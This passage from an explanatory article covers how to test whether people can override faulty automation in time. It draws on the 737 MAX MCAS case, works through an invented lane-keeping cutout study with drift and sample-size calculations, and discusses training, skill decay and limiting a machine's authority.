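| Judge by the slowest and weakest | Everyone finishes before harm is unavoidable | Strong: response times vary widely among both pilots and drivers |
| Measure force in the worst credible condition | The weakest user can apply it with the hands that are free, for as long as necessary | Strong: rig measurements of the trim wheel |
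| Examine the state left after the override | One person can control it and return it to normal | Strong but narrow: the contrast between flights 043 and 302 |
| Restore the power | The fault stays away, or returns with a warning and from a safe state | Strong but narrow: MCAS returned both times that crews restored the power |

The side effects need the most care. Feary and colleagues list conditions that make a test scenario realistic, including time pressure, distraction, conflicting goals and one problem masking another. They advise combining several of these, as happens in real accidents. Each of the 18 events in a related analysis involved at least six contributing factors.

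A pass criterion must also specify how many people to test. If 59 representative people try the override and all succeed, the tester can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of users would succeed in that scenario. The result applies only to that fault under those conditions, so it doesn't contradict the FAA's warning about error rates. This is a screening test, and the pass mark should be stricter if failure would kill many people.

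For an airliner, each test subject is a crew, so the same test would take 59 crews, or 118 pilots. That is too expensive to repeat for every possible failure. It would be reasonable for the few failures where the safety case depends on a quick human response, and the cost would give manufacturers a reason to rely on such responses less often.

No single facility can do all six checks. Testers can't surprise someone with a dangerous fault in real traffic, so they should test reactions to unexpected faults in a simulator. Simulators can get forces badly wrong, as the trim wheel tests showed, so testers should measure force on the real hardware and then check that the simulator matches it.

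### An invented lane-keeping cutout

Suppose a carmaker is testing a lane-keeping system with a cutout button on the steering wheel. The camera mistakes a repaired strip of road for a lane marking, and the motor steers the car toward the next lane. The results below are invented.

The team first works out how much time a driver has. The car is traveling at 110 km/h and is 1.8 meters wide, in a lane 3.6 meters wide. Another car is alongside in the middle of the next lane, so the gap between them is 1.8 meters. The motor accelerates the car sideways at 0.5 m/s². A driver who steers back can accelerate it the other way at 2 m/s², but the car keeps drifting until its sideways movement stops. If *a* is the sideways acceleration from the fault, *b* the correction and *t* the time until the driver's steering takes effect, then

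total drift = ½ × *a* × *t*² × (1 + *a* ÷ *b*)

With these values the drift is 0.3125 × *t*², which reaches 1.8 meters when *t* is 2.4 seconds. That is the deadline.

The team recruits 59 owners aged 19 to 81 and tells them the study is about navigation. After half an hour of uneventful driving in a simulator, each owner encounters the fault once.

| Check | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
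| Side effects | The false marking also sets off a cruise control message, and six drivers press the cruise control button first, but still steer back in time | Pass, but move or delay the message |
| Slowest drivers | The average time is 1.4 seconds, but two drivers take 2.9 and 3.4 | Fail |
| Force | Holding the wheel against the motor takes 30 newtons, or about 7 pounds, and the slowest driver needs 25 seconds to find the button; all can hold it | Pass |
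| State left | The button also switches off power steering, and turning at a junction then takes 150 newtons | Fail |
| Restoring power | Lane keeping resumes immediately and steers toward the same false marking | Fail |

The two slow drivers would drift 2.6 and 3.6 meters and hit the other car. Judging the design by the average would miss these crashes, because a driver who takes 1.4 seconds drifts only 0.6 meters. With two failures among 59 people, the true failure rate among drivers could be as high as 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

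The last two failures have fairly simple remedies. The same motor provides power steering and lane keeping, so the button should cancel only the lane-keeping command. After a cutout, the system should stay off until the driver switches it on again, then wait to steer until it has tracked both lane markings steadily for some time. The delay would not protect against a false marking that looks real for a long stretch, so the motor should also start gently.

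The deadline is harder to fix. Halving the motor's sideways acceleration to 0.25 m/s² extends it to about 3.6 seconds. The driver who took 3.4 seconds would then miss the other car by about 17 centimeters. But on a flat road at 110 km/h, the weaker system could follow only curves with a radius of at least 3.7 kilometers, compared with 1.9 before. The carmaker could keep the lower limit unless a second source, such as a map, confirms that the road bends. It would then have to repeat the test with 59 new drivers, because the first group knows about the fault.

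### Does practice carry over?

Better training is an alternative to changing the machine, but routine drills don't prepare people well for surprises, as the experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams showed. More varied practice seems to help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) had two small groups of pilots practice control problems in a simulator. One group's practice was predictable, while the other got varied problems without being told what to expect. The second group did better when a new problem came as a surprise. The experiment supports varied practice, but it had too few pilots to show how large the benefit would be in service.

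Skills also fade without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. The average loss was about 0.1 standard deviations within a day of training and 1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a normal distribution, a loss of 1.4 would put the average person at about the 8th percentile of newly trained people. Physical skills faded less than mental ones. These averages cover many kinds of task, so they are only a rough guide to any one of them.

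Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, even if they rarely practiced them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position or recognizing a failed instrument.

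Override training should therefore spend more time on telling faults apart than on moving the switch. A crew that has flipped the cutouts ten times after a runaway it was told to expect has practiced the skill least likely to fade. The training should also be repeated regularly. The FAA required one-time training for MAX pilots and also added special topics to their recurrent training. Car drivers have no such program, so a carmaker should assume that they have had no practice.

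### Limiting the machine instead

The FAA's main remedy for the 737 MAX was to limit MCAS so that pilots no longer have to override it quickly. Limiting how fast a machine acts, as in the lane-keeping example, gives people more time, but limiting how far it can go may remove the time limit, because a pilot can hold the controls against a small mistrim for as long as it takes to work out what is wrong.

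This approach allowed the FAA to accept a function that shuts itself off, without requiring the third sensor that commenters wanted. The FAA reasoned that a system has to survive a single failure only if the aircraft needs that system to continue flying and land safely.

The most direct drawback is losing the function when it might be useful. Once the sensors disagree, the airline must make repairs before the next flight, and a pilot who nears a stall in the meantime will not feel the column become heavier. The FAA considers this acceptable because the pilot can still lower the nose by pushing the column forward.

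The sensor comparison does not catch every failure. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS continues with the other for the rest of that flight, and a bird strike on that second sensor could then trigger it wrongly. Two sensors that broke in the same way at the same moment could also trigger it wrongly, since a sensor that loses its vane gives a high reading. The FAA considers the first combination extremely improbable and the second even less likely than two sensors failing one after the other. The limit on movement would still protect the aircraft in both cases, because MCAS would act only once and, in the agency's tests, pilots could control the result with the column, the thumb switches or both.

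Each safeguard in the extra software also needs testing and may occasionally switch off a healthy function. The two flight computers now monitor each other, and the software has to handle a sensor whose reading swings back and forth, as well as two sensors whose readings differ by just less than the 5.5-degree threshold.

Limits don't remove the need to test with people either. In September 2020, airline pilots with varied experience from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried the new MAX procedures. The aircraft had been redesigned and experts had already reviewed the checklists, but the evaluation still found three places where the checklist for unreliable airspeed might need refining.

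The limited MCAS is still a better design than the original with a faster cutout, because losing the function on a few flights is far less dangerous than a crew responding too slowly. Nuclear engineers reached a similar conclusion long ago. Many reactor designs follow a 30-minute rule, which requires automatic systems to cope with an accident for that long before an operator has to act.

This works only if a machine can do its job with limited power. Lane keeping can do part of its job that way, but automatic emergency braking can't, because braking gently enough to be harmless in a false alarm would also be too gentle to prevent many crashes. Its designers have to make false braking rare and then show that ordinary drivers can override it when it happens.
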